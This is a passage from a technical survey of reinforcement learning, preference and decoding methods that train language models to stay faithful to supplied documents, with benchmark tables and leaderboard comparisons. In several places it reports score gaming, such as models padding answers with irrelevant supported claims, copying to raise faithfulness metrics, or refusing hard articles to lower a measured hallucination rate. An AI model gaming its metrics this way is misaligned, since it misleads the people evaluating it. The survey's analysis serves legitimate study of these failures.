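where $\alpha$ is now a discount between 0 and 1. The best setting was 0. If an output with an advantage of +1.07 has three steps and the second is unfaithful, the steps get +1.07, 0 and +1.07. In an output with an advantage of −1.60, the same steps would get 0, −1.60 and 0, so the model isn't punished for the sound part of a failed attempt.

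For Qwen, the new answer reward without this filter cut hallucination from plain GRPO's 14.4% to 8.8%, but correctness fell from 82.8% to 79.8%. The filter without the new reward did worse on both measures, with 12.0% hallucination and 77.8% correctness. Using both gave 7.3% hallucination and 82.4% correctness. The share of faithful steps rose from 51.4% to 82.5% during training, while plain GRPO and TruthRL brought no meaningful improvement. The checking added 13.7% to the computing time.

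The method requires training data with annotated evidence, which few tasks have. Its standard is also stricter than faithfulness, because a step that correctly reports an irrelevant fact from the documents counts as unfaithful.

In *GRACE*, Pham, Le and Luu (2026) built a dataset for training such verifiers. They collected about 160,000 chains of reasoning from ten models on four datasets, two that require combining facts from several passages and two that require deduction from one. Three language models labeled each step as faithful or unfaithful to the supplied text. The training set has 6,915 chains on which these labels mostly agreed. For the test set, people labeled 437 chains on which the labeling models had disagreed, with a kappa of 0.82. Of the test chains with at least one unfaithful step, 49.5% still ended in the right answer, though the test chains were chosen for difficulty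 and may not be typical.

They then fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on the training set to act as a verifier during reinforcement learning. The total reward for an output is the F1 word overlap between its answer and the correct one, plus the share of its steps that the verifier accepts, minus 1 if the format is wrong. A correctly formatted output with an F1 of 0.8 and three of four steps accepted receives a reward of 1.55. The table compares GRPO with and without the step reward for three sizes of Qwen3. Two larger models, from the Qwen and Gemma families, judged the steps.

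| Size | Training | Answers, deduction | Answers, several passages | Faithful steps (Qwen) | Faithful steps (Gemma) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | None | 50.7 | 17.7 | 67.7 | 68.2 |
| 1.7B | Answer reward | 53.5 | 39.1 | 63.6 | 64.8 |
| 1.7B | Answer and step reward | 56.0 | 40.1 | 74.6 | 74.1 |
| 4B | None | 69.5 | 49.1 | 77.3 | 74.3 |
| 4B | Answer reward | 70.2 | 53.8 | 77.7 | 75.6 |
| 4B | Answer and step reward | 72.3 | 55.2 | 78.7 | 76.2 |
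| 8B | None | 69.7 | 53.2 | 78.3 | 78.4 |
| 8B | Answer reward | 73.5 | 60.2 | 76.1 | 77.5 |
| 8B | Answer and step reward | 73.9 | 63.5 | 79.1 | 79.8 |

With the answer reward alone, answers improved at every size, but the steps became less faithful in the smallest and largest models. The step reward reversed this decline and improved the answers further. But the faithfulness gains over the untrained 4B and 8B models are only one or two points, and the Qwen judge had also helped label the verifier's training data. The share of faithful steps can also rise if the model adds easy steps that restate the source. Unlike FaithRL, this method gives every step the same advantage, so a bad step in a good chain is still reinforced.

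Pham, Vu and colleagues measured how little an advantage for the whole answer distinguishes between sentences. Among the sentences whose probability GRPO changed, it raised 72.0% of the copied ones and 75.5% of those that the model had written itself and the passages supported. Their remedy gives each sentence its own credit. The credit is zero if at least half of the words are in copied runs of five or more, if the sentence is empty, or if the checker's probability of support, $p$, is 0.5 or less. Otherwise it is

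$$1 - \frac{\ln p}{\ln 0.5}$$

which gives 0.85 for a probability of 0.9 and 0.26 for 0.6. GRPO then standardizes these credits over all sentences in the group's answers, so a copied sentence always ranks last, even in an otherwise excellent answer.

In tests of four models on five datasets, training cut the error rate of self-written sentences by a median of 38%, and the models wrote more supported sentences of their own in every case. People confirmed a smaller improvement in one of these settings, where they found 33.2% of the model's sentences unsupported before training and 24.8% after. But the method rewards writing, so the models refused less often even when the passages didn't contain an answer. The method also counts a close paraphrase as the model's own writing.

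### Rewards for long answers

When a long answer has no supplied source, the reward has to come from a search for evidence. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) uses

$$r = \frac{F}{T+1} + \lambda \log(1+F) + \mu\, \mathbf{1}[\text{better than the base model's answer}]$$

where $T$ is the number of claims and $F$ the number that the evidence supports. A language model decides whether the answer is better overall, and a malformed output gets −1. The share of supported claims alone would favor an answer with two claims, both supported, over one with nine supported out of ten. The extra 1 in the denominator reverses that, since 9/11 is more than 2/3, and the second term favors detail more strongly.

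This reward protects against very short answers but encourages padding. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) retrained a model with it and found that 36% of the model's biographies contained claims that were supported but irrelevant to the prompt. The reward rose with the number of such claims.

They reproduced five factuality methods, three of which use reinforcement learning, and none of the five fully matched its published results. The table compares the three reinforcement learning methods on Llama-3.1-8B. FactGRPO is their name for the method above, while KnowRL and FAITH were designed around short questions. The last column combines precision and recall over relevant claims only.

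| Training | TruthfulQA accuracy | Claims per biography | Supported claims | Relevant-claim score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.6 | 27.6 | 35.1% | 32.5 |
| KnowRL | 40.3 | 29.8 | 28.1% | 29.1 |
| FactGRPO | 23.1 | 25.4 | 34.2% | 34.2 |
| FAITH | 17.0 | 0.6 | 37.4% | 3.6 |

FAITH had the highest share of supported claims because it wrote almost nothing when asked for a biography. FactGRPO's gain of 1.7 points in the last column is statistically significant but small, and its accuracy on TruthfulQA fell by 18 points. These results are weaker evidence against the methods than they look, because Amatya and colleagues trained each method only once, updated small add-on weights instead of the full model, and gave FactGRPO a tenth of its published training. The results do show that the gains are hard to obtain without the original setup.

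Rewards may be more dependable when answers can be checked against a source and the reward also accounts for omissions. *Optimizing Long-Form Clinical Text Generation with Claim-Based Rewards* (2025) used GRPO with rewards for grounding and completeness. On two clinical summarization datasets, precision and recall both improved when measured with the same metric that supplied the reward, and GPT-5, as a separate judge, found fewer omissions and hallucinations. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also combines recall and precision in one reward, but for long answers without a source.

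### Whether training for reasoning raises hallucination

Most reinforcement learning for reasoning uses mathematics or code and rewards only correct final answers. The effect of this training on hallucination is disputed. *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?* (2025) notes that DeepSeek-R1's developers reported better results on SimpleQA, a test of obscure facts, while OpenAI reported more hallucination for o3. In the paper's tests, models that had supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning generally hallucinated less. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a survey, reports that either stage alone tends to increase hallucination. Another survey, *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025), cites several studies in which reasoning models hallucinated more than other models and had more trouble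 declining unanswerable questions.

Part of the disagreement may arise because some studies count wrong answers and others check whether the reasoning is faithful. In the FaithRL experiments, where the models had documents to work from, GRPO with a correctness reward nearly halved Llama's rate of wrong answers. Qwen's fell only from 16.2% to 14.4%, and Qwen almost stopped declining answerable questions. In the GRACE experiments, the same kind of reward improved answers but made the reasoning less faithful at two of three model sizes. *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (2026), whose method is also called FaithRL, reports that GRPO with only an answer reward made unfaithful reasoning behind correct answers worse in small models.

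Checking the facts in each step does not always reduce hallucination either. *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025) proposes one such method, FSPO. In Gui and colleagues' comparison, FSPO lowered Llama's hallucination rate to 11.8% but raised Qwen's to 18.3%, higher than before any training.

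## Training models to rely on retrieved or supplied documents

Some of the reinforcement learning experiments supplied the passages a model needed to answer a question. A system that answers from a large collection has to find those passages first. The usual design is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG):

1. Cut the documents into short passages and store each one with a vector that represents its meaning.
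2. Turn the user's question into a vector and find the passages with the most similar vectors.
3. Put those passages and the question into the model's prompt.
4. Have the model write an answer.

In *The Extractive-Abstractive Spectrum*, a study of cited answers, Worledge, Hashimoto and Guestrin (2024) took the text of the top 50 Google results for a question, split it into pieces of about 1,000 characters, and gave GPT-4 the most relevant ones.

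Retrieval puts facts in the prompt but doesn't ensure that the model uses them. The model can ignore the passages, rely on what it memorized in pre-training instead, or answer when the passages contain no answer. Tamber, Bao and colleagues report in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* that language models still often add unsupported claims or contradict the passages, even when the passages are relevant.

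As in early summarization, the source must support the model's output. But XSum and CNN/DailyMail articles are usually short, while current tests use documents of up to 32,000 tokens. Those articles are also always the right sources for their summaries, whereas retrieved passages can be irrelevant, outdated or wrong, and sometimes the model should say that they don't contain the answer.

### When the document and the model's memory disagree

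In an example from *Context-Fidelity Boosting* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2026), the supplied text is about the 2024 Olympics in Paris, but the model's memory favors Tokyo, the previous host. Suppose the question is which city hosted the latest Summer Olympics, and the model considers only these two answers. It gives each one a score, called a logit, and turns the scores into probabilities. With invented numbers:

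| Prompt | Logit for Paris | Logit for Tokyo | Probability of Paris |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 1 | 6 | 0.7% |
| Passage and question | 4 | 5 | 27% |

The passage has raised the probability of Paris a great deal, but the model will still usually answer Tokyo.

Here the passage is right and the model's memory is out of date. If the model were given the mistaken source that said the Sydney Harbour Bridge opened in 1923, its memory would be right instead. Training for faithfulness teaches the model to follow the text in both cases, since it often can't tell which case it is in. That makes sense for a company's own manuals, but it is riskier for pages from the open web, because the model becomes more likely to repeat their errors.

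FaithEval, a multiple-choice test, measures this preference with passages that contradict common knowledge. In *Teaching Large Language Models to Maintain Contextual Faithfulness*, Si, Zhao and colleagues (2025) report that GPT-4o got 96.3% of the questions right with no passage, but chose the passage's answer only 47.5% of the time when given one. An answer marked wrong when the passage is supplied may well be true. Scores for the Qwen2.5 models fell steadily with size, from 56.1% at 7 billion parameters to 45.2% at 72 billion. Larger models memorize more, so they have more knowledge for a passage to contradict. Reasoning before answering seems to help, since Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 45.6% without it and 57.0% with it.

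### CANOE: short questions with checkable answers

Si and colleagues designed CANOE to train models to follow supplied passages without relying on human labels. Rewards are easiest to compute when an answer is a word or two, so they train on questions with short answers and try to carry the effect over to long ones.

They collected about 30,000 facts from the database Wikidata, each with a subject, a relation and an object, such as "Super Mario, country of origin, Japan". GPT-4o wrote a passage and a question for each training example, and the object served as the correct answer. The 10,000 finished examples are of four types:

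- **Straightforward:** the passage states the answer.
- **Reasoning-required:** the model has to connect two to four facts.
- **Inconsistent:** the passage mixes text from up to three examples in random order, so the model has to find the relevant part.
- **Counterfactual:** a similar but false answer replaces the true one before GPT-4o writes the passage.

CANOE trains with a version of GRPO, which compares several outputs for the same source. Each output has to contain some reasoning, a long answer in full sentences and a short answer of a few words. It can earn three rewards of 1 point each:

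1. The short answer exactly matches the correct one.
2. The long answer leads to the correct one. To check this, the model answers the question again with its own long answer in place of the passage.
3. The output has the required format.

Suppose a counterfactual passage has Super Mario coming from Brazil, and the model writes three outputs in the right format.

| Long answer | Short answer | Short reward | Long reward | Total | Advantage |
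|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Super Mario originated in Brazil. | Brazil | 1 | 1 | 3 | +1.22 |
| Super Mario comes from a large country. | Brazil | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Super Mario originated in Japan. | Japan | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1.22 |

The second reward tests faithfulness indirectly and has two weaknesses. A long answer that mentions Brazil can earn the point even if it adds an invented detail, such as the city where Mario's creator was born. The vague second answer might also have earned the point if the passage had given the true country, because the model could have filled in "Japan" from memory. The counterfactual examples remove this second weakness.

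The table gives results for Llama-3-8B. For ConFiQA, FaithEval and FollowRAG, it shows the percentage of correct answers. ConFiQA and FaithEval use passages that contradict known facts, while FollowRAG uses passages from real searches, which are often noisy and may lack the answer. For summarization (XSum), text simplification (WikiLarge) and long answers from a passage (CLAPNQ), the table shows the percentage of outputs in which MiniCheck, an automatic checker, found no unsupported statement.

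| Model | ConFiQA | FaithEval | FollowRAG | XSum | WikiLarge | CLAPNQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 58.2 | 52.0 | 44.8 | 64.2 | 77.1 | 58.5 |
| … with ordinary fine-tuning on the same data | 70.3 | 43.0 | 21.0 | 62.2 | 74.2 | 55.3 |
| … with SCOPE, trained on XSum | 64.6 | 55.7 | 46.2 | 70.3 | 80.3 | 59.8 |
| … with CANOE | 80.9 | 74.6 | 51.7 | 74.4 | 84.4 | 64.9 |
| GPT-4o | 42.7 | 47.5 | 57.8 | 80.7 | 88.1 | 70.3 |

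CANOE improved every score. Its training carried over to long outputs, and on XSum it beat SCOPE, which had trained on that dataset. The reward method mattered as much as the data. On five of the six scores in the table, ordinary fine-tuning on the same examples either lowered the score or left the model far behind CANOE. On FollowRAG, ordinary fine-tuning cut accuracy by more than half.

Si and colleagues emphasize that CANOE outperforms GPT-4o overall, with an average score of 73.6 to 65.3. But GPT-4o did better on FollowRAG and on all three long-output tasks. CANOE's lead comes mostly from three tests in which the passage contradicts known facts, and without them GPT-4o would lead by 75.3 to 72.1. CANOE also gained only 6.9 points on real search passages, compared with more than 22 on both ConFiQA and FaithEval, which use constructed conflicts.

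Another headline figure, a 22.6-point rise in the average score, partly reflects a change in answer format. The score counts a short answer only if it exactly matches the correct one. On one set of factual questions, exact matches rose from 11.4% to 82.7%, but the share of outputs containing the right answer rose only from 59.3% to 84.9%. The model had learned to answer briefly as well as correctly. If any output containing the answer counts, the average gain is 16.2 points.

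Leaving out parts of the method shows what each contributes. In the table, short-answer accuracy is the average across the short-answer tests, the supported column is the average across the three long-output tasks, and quality is GPT-4o's rating of the long outputs.

| Version | Short-answer accuracy | Supported | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 51.9 | 66.6 | 64.3 |
| Full CANOE | 73.1 | 74.6 | 79.7 |
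| No reward for long answers (plain GRPO) | 66.6 | – | 23.5 |
| No counterfactual examples | 67.8 | 69.7 | 73.7 |
| No reasoning-required examples | 69.4 | 71.7 | 75.3 |
| No inconsistent examples | 70.2 | 70.2 | 72.5 |

With plain GRPO, the model copied fragments of the source even when the task called for full sentences. Si and colleagues left out the model's support score because the copying made the score meaningless. Counterfactual examples were the most useful type for short answers, but about three quarters of the accuracy gain remained without them.

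Training on false passages didn't seem to damage the model's own knowledge, since its accuracy without a passage held steady. A more serious limitation is that every training question has an answer, so the rewards don't teach the model to decline. One of the paper's examples suggests that the trained model may answer too readily. Asked what Greeks say when they break plates, the Qwen model without CANOE training replied that the passages did not specifically mention it. The CANOE model found a sitcom character who shouts "Opa!" after breaking plates and suggested that this might be a Greek custom. The guess is good, but the first reply was arguably more faithful.

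### Training on conflicts alone

Context-DPO, an earlier method, focuses on cases where the passage conflicts with the model's memory. It applies DPO to pairs of short answers, one that follows the passage and one that doesn't. In the Olympic example, "Paris" would be the preferred answer and "Tokyo" the rejected one. Because the two answers have the same prompt and similar form, the loss acts almost entirely on whether the model follows the passage or its memory.

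Si and colleagues compared Context-DPO with CANOE. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on ConFiQA, FaithEval and FollowRAG, and the percentage of supported outputs on XSum.

| Model | Training | ConFiQA | FaithEval | FollowRAG | XSum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | None | 58.2 | 52.0 | 44.8 | 64.2 |
| Llama-3-8B | Context-DPO | 72.9 | 37.5 | 43.8 | 65.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | None | 61.0 | 56.1 | 45.3 | 63.4 |
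| Qwen2.5-7B | Context-DPO | 70.6 | 45.7 | 43.7 | 60.2 |

Context-DPO worked well on ConFiQA, which comes from the same researchers, but made both models worse on FaithEval. Both tests use passages that contradict known facts, so models that had simply learned to trust the passage should have improved on both. FaithEval's multiple-choice format may partly explain the drop, because ordinary fine-tuning on short answers also lowered scores there. Scores on real search passages and summaries barely changed or fell slightly. These figures come from the developers of a competing method, who may not have tuned Context-DPO as carefully as their own.

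### Training models to cite passages

A citation lets the reader check a claim without reading every passage, but a sentence often needs more than one citation. Worledge and colleagues give the example "Jupiter's largest moon, Ganymede, has a diameter of 5,268 km." One quotation in their sources establishes that Ganymede is the largest moon and another gives the diameter, so citing only the second would leave "largest moon" unsupported.

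In one study, people evaluated seven systems that ranged from lists of quotations to freely written answers. The freer systems scored up to 200% higher for usefulness, but the share of properly cited sentences fell by as much as 50%, and people took up to three times as long to check the citations. Google Gemini gave useful answers, but with its 2024 checking feature it properly cited only 15.0% of its sentences. A model trained only to cite well could therefore do so by quoting more and explaining less.

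*Self-RAG* (Asai, Wu and colleagues, 2024) trains a model to judge the support for its own sentences:

1. GPT-4 labels a set of examples. The labels record whether an answer needs retrieval, whether a passage is relevant, how far the passage supports the answer, and how useful the answer is. A smaller model, the critic, learns to predict these labels.
2. The critic adds labels to a large set of training answers, in the form of special tokens, along with retrieved passages.
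3. The main model trains on this text with the ordinary maximum likelihood loss, which skips the passages. It learns to write both the answers and the labels.
4. In use, the model writes a possible next segment for each retrieved passage. The system ranks the segments partly by how probable the model considers the labels for relevance and full support. The passage behind the chosen segment becomes its citation.

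The training loss doesn't penalize unsupported text, so most of the benefit has to come from using the special tokens' probabilities to choose among outputs, as with the rejection symbol that Cao and colleagues added to a summarizer. If the critic labels a related passage as supporting when it isn't, the main model learns the same error and attaches a misleading citation.

### Changing the decoding instead of the model

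Decoding methods leave the model's weights alone and adjust its logits as it writes. Context-aware decoding (CAD) runs the model both with and without the passage and exaggerates the difference:

$$\tilde{l}(w) = (1+\alpha)\,l_{\text{with}}(w) - \alpha\,l_{\text{without}}(w)$$

where $l(w)$ is the logit of token $w$. In the Olympic example with $\alpha = 0.5$, Paris gets 1.5 × 4 − 0.5 × 1 = 5.5 and Tokyo gets 1.5 × 5 − 0.5 × 6 = 4.5. The probability of Paris rises from 27% to 73%.

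Context-Fidelity Boosting (CFB) instead raises the logit of every token that occurs in the source. It borrows this idea from watermarking, which makes certain words slightly more likely so that software can later recognize the text as machine-written. There are three versions:

- **Static** boosting adds the same amount $\delta$ each time. If $\delta$ is 2 and the passage mentions only Paris, its logit rises to 6 and its probability to 73%. But if the passage also mentions Tokyo, both logits rise by 2 and nothing changes.
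- **Context-aware** boosting sets the amount to $\delta_{\min} + (\delta_{\max} - \delta_{\min})D$, where $D$ measures how much the passage changes the model's prediction, from 0 (not at all) to 1. With limits of 1 and 5 and a $D$ of 0.25, the boost is again 2. The published algorithm computes $D$ once, before the answer begins.
- **Token-aware** boosting multiplies that amount by a relevance score, based on the model's attention to each source word and on similarity in meaning. If Paris scores 1.5 and Tokyo 0.5, their boosts are 3 and 1, so Paris wins even when the passage mentions both.

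Zhang and colleagues compared CFB with CAD and two other decoding methods, ADACAD and COIECD. The table gives results for Mistral-7B and Llama-2-13B. FactKB is an automatic score of factual consistency. The passages in NQ-Synth agree with what the model learned in training, and those in NQ-Swap contradict it.

| Method | XSum FactKB, Mistral | XSum FactKB, Llama | NQ-Synth accuracy, Mistral | NQ-Synth accuracy, Llama | NQ-Swap accuracy, Mistral | NQ-Swap accuracy, Llama |
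|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAD | 39.2 | 26.9 | 48.2 | 47.9 | 50.1 | 44.9 |
| ADACAD | 29.2 | 38.8 | 48.3 | 39.7 | 73.8 | 74.2 |
| COIECD | 27.1 | 9.5 | 20.7 | 20.6 | 3.2 | 1.5 |
| CFB, static | 54.3 | 54.4 | 56.6 | 56.0 | 36.1 | 26.0 |
| CFB, context-aware | 56.0 | 55.0 | 56.5 | 56.0 | 36.0 | 26.0 |
| CFB, token-aware | 48.7 | 37.9 | 60.1 | 64.0 | 35.7 | 11.1 |

CFB did best on summaries and when the passage agreed with memory, but CAD and ADACAD did much better when the two conflicted. This is probably because CAD subtracts what the model would have predicted from memory, whereas CFB only raises the scores of words in the source, and a strong memory can outweigh a fixed boost. The adaptive version was hardly better than the static one, and the token-aware version did worse on XSum.

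The main comparison leaves out ordinary decoding, so it doesn't show how much CFB improves an unmodified model. COIECD's accuracy of 1.5% on NQ-Swap also suggests that the setup didn't suit every competing method. Even so, these methods are easy to try on a model with open weights. They don't work through a service that hides the model's logits, and a model can still combine the boosted source words into a false statement.

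### Where leading models stand

Two public leaderboards test grounding, meaning how well the supplied text supports a model's answer. Google's FACTS Grounding gives the model a document, a request such as for a summary or an explanation, and an instruction to use only that document. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) describes the second version, in which GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each judge whether the document supports every claim that needs support. A response fails if any of those claims is unsupported, and the score is the average of the two judges' pass rates.

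A response also fails if it doesn't properly address the request. For example, a response to a request for the main advantages and disadvantages of wind energy would fail if it said only "Wind energy is good because it is renewable and clean, but it has some challenges too." Without this rule, a score based purely on faithfulness would reward vague answers.

The judges make many mistakes. Cheng and colleagues tested them on 320 responses that people had labelled. The published rates imply the following counts.

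| Judge | Version of the benchmark | Grounded responses accepted (of 252) | Ungrounded responses caught (of 68) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | First | 249 | 10 |
| GPT-4o | First | 223 | 20 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | First | 198 | 19 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Second | 210 | 33 |
| GPT-5 | Second | 183 | 46 |

The new judges catch many more unsupported responses, but GPT-5 also rejects more than a quarter of the good ones. A score of 70% therefore doesn't mean that 30% of a model's responses are unfaithful. It also isn't comparable with scores on the first version, where the top score at launch was 83.6% (Google DeepMind, 2024).

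In December 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro led the second version with 74.2%, ahead of Gemini 2.5 Flash (69.9%), GPT-5 (69.6%) and Gemini 3 Pro (69.0%). By March 2026, GPT-5.2 led the public leaderboard with 76.17%, according to Doroshenko, who writes a newsletter on AI benchmarks. Newer models have since replaced all of these.

The other leaderboard comes from Vectara, a company that sells retrieval software. The current version, launched in late 2025, tests models on summaries of more than 7,700 articles on subjects such as law, medicine and technology. The prompt forbids outside knowledge and inference. Vectara's own detection model, HHEM, scores each summary from 0 to 1, and a score below 0.5 counts as a hallucination.

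Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had the lowest hallucination rate at launch, 3.3%. Gemini 3 Pro's was 13.6%, and GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Grok 4 and DeepSeek-R1 all exceeded 10%. Strong reasoning models did worse than a small, cheap one, possibly because they infer more than the passage states, which the prompt forbids. HHEM could also penalize some styles of summary more than others.

Vectara leaves refusals out of the hallucination rate and separately reports how many articles each model summarized. Its published ranking of the top 25 includes only models that summarized at least 95% of the articles. A model could still lower its rate by refusing articles it would hallucinate on. If it would hallucinate on 10 articles in 100 and refuses five of those 10, it meets the 95% requirement and its rate falls from 10% to 5.3%.

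Every request in FACTS Grounding can be answered from the supplied document, and Vectara's leaderboard gives models one article at a time. A good score on either therefore doesn't show that a model will detect when passages are irrelevant or contradict each other.

### Grounding compared with recall

A model can recall many facts and still be poor at keeping to a document. The FACTS suite tests the two abilities separately. In its recall test, Parametric, the model answers questions such as "Who played harmonica on 'The Rockford Files' theme song?" without documents or a search tool. In a third test, the model can search the web. The table gives accuracy in December 2025, as reported by Cheng and colleagues.

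| Model | Grounding | Recall | Web search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.2 | 63.2 | 63.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 69.9 | 30.7 | 60.0 |
| GPT-5 | 69.6 | 55.8 | 77.7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.0 | 76.4 | 83.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 62.1 | 30.6 | 73.2 |
| GPT-5 mini | 58.3 | 16.0 | 67.9 |
| Grok 4 | 54.7 | 58.6 | 75.3 |
| o3 | 36.2 | 57.1 | 74.8 |

Gemini 2.5 Flash recalled half as many facts as Gemini 2.5 Pro but was nearly as good at grounding. OpenAI's o3 did far better on recall than on grounding. A low recall score doesn't always mean that a model makes many false statements. Claude models, for example, seem to decline more questions and to be more accurate on those they attempt.

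Grounding can get worse while other abilities improve. From Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3 Pro, recall rose by 13.2 points and web search by 19.9, while grounding fell by 5.2, more than the margin of error. Google DeepMind's *FACTS Benchmark Suite* (2025), which announced these results, highlights the two gains but reports the fall only in its results table.

The announcement and the accompanying paper explain in detail how Google tests for grounding, but not how it trains Gemini for it. They don't disclose whether Gemini was trained with conflicting passages, preference pairs or a faithfulness reward, or how much of each Google used. The scores measure how well the finished models perform, so they can't be used to determine which training objective was responsible.

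## Whether higher scores mean more faithful text

Nearly every training method described so far raised at least one faithfulness score, but a score can rise without the model getting better at using its source. The model may copy more of the source, learn to make errors the metric doesn't detect, or make fewer claims.

### Copying

Copying is the safest way to be faithful. Pham and colleagues sorted 131,087 human-labelled sentences from retrieval-based answers by how much they copied. In the tenth that copied least, 13.7% of sentences contained an error, compared with 0.6% in the tenth that copied most. Picking the best-scoring of eight sampled answers also increased copying for every model and dataset they tried. A ranking or preference method that uses such a score therefore favors copying from the start.

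Researchers usually measure copying with two figures that *Newsroom* introduced. Coverage is the share of the output's words that belong to passages copied from the source, where a passage can be a single word. Density is the average length of the copied passage to which each word belongs:

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{f} |f|, \qquad \text{density} = \frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{f} |f|^2$$

Here $|y|$ is the number of words in the output, and $f$ runs over the copied passages. Suppose the source is "Lampard scored more goals for club and country than Carrick".

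| Output | Lengths of copied passages | Coverage | Density |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lampard scored more goals than Carrick | 4, 2 | 1.00 | 3.33 |
| Carrick scored more goals than Lampard | 1, 3, 1, 1 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| Lampard outscored Carrick | 1, 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Gerrard outscored Carrick | 1 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

The second output reverses the facts using only words from the source, so full coverage doesn't guarantee faithfulness. Low coverage can come from rephrasing the source, as with "outscored", or from inventing something, as with "Gerrard".

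Dreyer, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Tradeoff Between Abstractiveness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, tested how much copying alone affects faithfulness. They fine-tuned BART on each dataset and then changed only the decoding. For each copied passage, the decoder multiplies the summary's probability by

$$2^{-|f|^2/h^2}$$

With $h = 4$, copying four words in a row halves the probability, and copying eight divides it by 16. Using the inverse of this factor rewards copying instead. Crowd workers then judged one random sentence from each summary. In the table, "rephrasing" is a score from 0 to 100, with higher scores for summaries that share fewer word sequences with their source, and "faithful" is the percentage of summaries judged consistent with their source. Each Multi-News summary covers several articles.

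| Decoding | CNN/DailyMail: rephrasing | Faithful | Multi-News: rephrasing | Faithful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying rewarded | 9.7 | 94.8 | 26.8 | 82.2 |
| Ordinary | 17.6 | 91.2 | 37.0 | 73.5 |
| Copying penalized ($h = 4$) | 43.5 | 87.0 | 56.1 | 68.5 |
| Copying penalized ($h = 2$) | 70.8 | 76.7 | 76.2 | 53.5 |

The penalty may exaggerate the effect because it forces the model to use wordings to which it assigns low probability. The first row is more informative because it shows that rewarding copying raised faithfulness scores by 3.6 and 8.7 points without further training. A new training objective that happened to increase copying would look just as successful.

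Dreyer and colleagues propose a score that corrects for this by averaging faithfulness and rephrasing, with twice the weight on faithfulness. On CNN/DailyMail, ordinary decoding scores 66.7 and decoding with the strongest penalty scores 74.7, even though the penalty raised the share of unfaithful summaries from about 9% to 23%. They also propose comparing models at the same level of rephrasing, which avoids this problem.

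### Comparing a method with models that copy as much

Ladhak, Durmus and colleagues (2021), in *Faithful or Extractive?*, had made a similar comparison using control models:

1. Compute the coverage of every reference in the training set, and divide the examples into four groups from least to most copied.
2. Fine-tune BART on each group in the ordinary way. This gives four controls that copy to different degrees.
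3. Have three crowd workers judge each model's summaries of 200 articles. A model's score is the percentage of "faithful" verdicts.
4. Plot the controls' faithfulness against their coverage and join the points. A method does more than encourage copying if it lies above this curve at its own coverage.

They avoided CNN/DailyMail because its references copy too much from the source articles, and XSum because too many of its references contain hallucinations. The table gives their results on Gigaword, and its last column compares each model with a straight line between the two nearest controls.

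| Model | Coverage | Faithfulness | Distance from the curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control 1 (least copying) | 50.25 | 71.83 | – |
| Control 2 | 60.57 | 79.50 | – |
| Control 3 | 73.64 | 86.67 | – |
| Control 4 (most copying) | 86.94 | 89.17 | – |
| Ordinary BART | 76.12 | 83.33 | −3.8 |
| Loss truncation | 79.55 | 87.17 | −0.6 |
| DAE masking | 78.23 | 86.33 | −1.2 |
| Selector | 64.58 | 84.17 | +2.5 |

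Loss truncation and DAE masking both produced more faithful text than ordinary BART, but neither beat the controls. On WikiHow, only DAE masking beat them. Ladhak and colleagues conclude that most of the improvement from such methods comes from copying.

The Gigaword figures support a weaker conclusion. Ordinary BART is itself well below the curve, and moving along the curve from its coverage to that of loss truncation would add only about 0.6 points of faithfulness. Loss truncation gained 3.8. Extra copying therefore explains little of the gain, but the method still did no better than choosing training examples by how much their references copy. (With 200 summaries per model, differences of a point or two could also be chance.)

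The selector's summaries copied much less than ordinary BART's and were about as faithful. For each article, the selector checks the four controls' summaries with a version of FactCC fine-tuned on the human verdicts, then picks the least copied one that FactCC accepts. Choosing by the human verdicts instead gave 98.0% faithfulness at a coverage of 63.55, so nearly every article had a faithful summary among the four.

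Wan and Bansal later compared FactPEGASUS with the same Gigaword curve, using the same articles and the same questions for crowd workers, and found that it lay above the curve. This is good evidence that training can improve faithfulness beyond the effect of copying, but it covers only one dataset of short headlines. It also depends on the human ratings, because the DAE metric showed almost no difference between FactPEGASUS, with errors in 19.3% of its Gigaword sentences, and BART-base, with errors in 19.7%.

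For FactGen, Lan and colleagues measured copying on XSum but did not train controls.

| Summaries | Coverage | Density |
|---|---|---|
| References | 0.623 | 0.973 |
| BART | 0.700 | 1.369 |
| Unlikelihood | 0.693 | 1.320 |
| CLIFF | 0.719 | 1.491 |
| Loss truncation | 0.721 | 1.560 |
| FactGen | 0.617 | 1.024 |

CLIFF and loss truncation copy more than BART, while FactGen copies less, so more copying can't explain FactGen's improvement over BART. But this doesn't show that FactGen would beat a control. On Gigaword, control 3, which had no faithfulness objective, also copied less than ordinary BART and was more faithful. Low coverage is also hard to interpret on XSum, because the references have nearly the same coverage as FactGen and most contain unsupported details.

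Training can also directly discourage copying. In *Elastic Weight Removal for Faithful and Abstractive Dialogue Generation* (2023), Daheim, Dziri and colleagues noticed that discouraging only hallucination in dialogue could increase copying. They therefore fine-tuned one copy of a model on hallucinated replies and another on replies that rephrase their source. They subtracted the first copy's weight changes from the original model and added the second's, scaling each change by an estimate of how strongly that weight affects the output. In a human evaluation, the method improved both paraphrasing and how well the source supported the replies.

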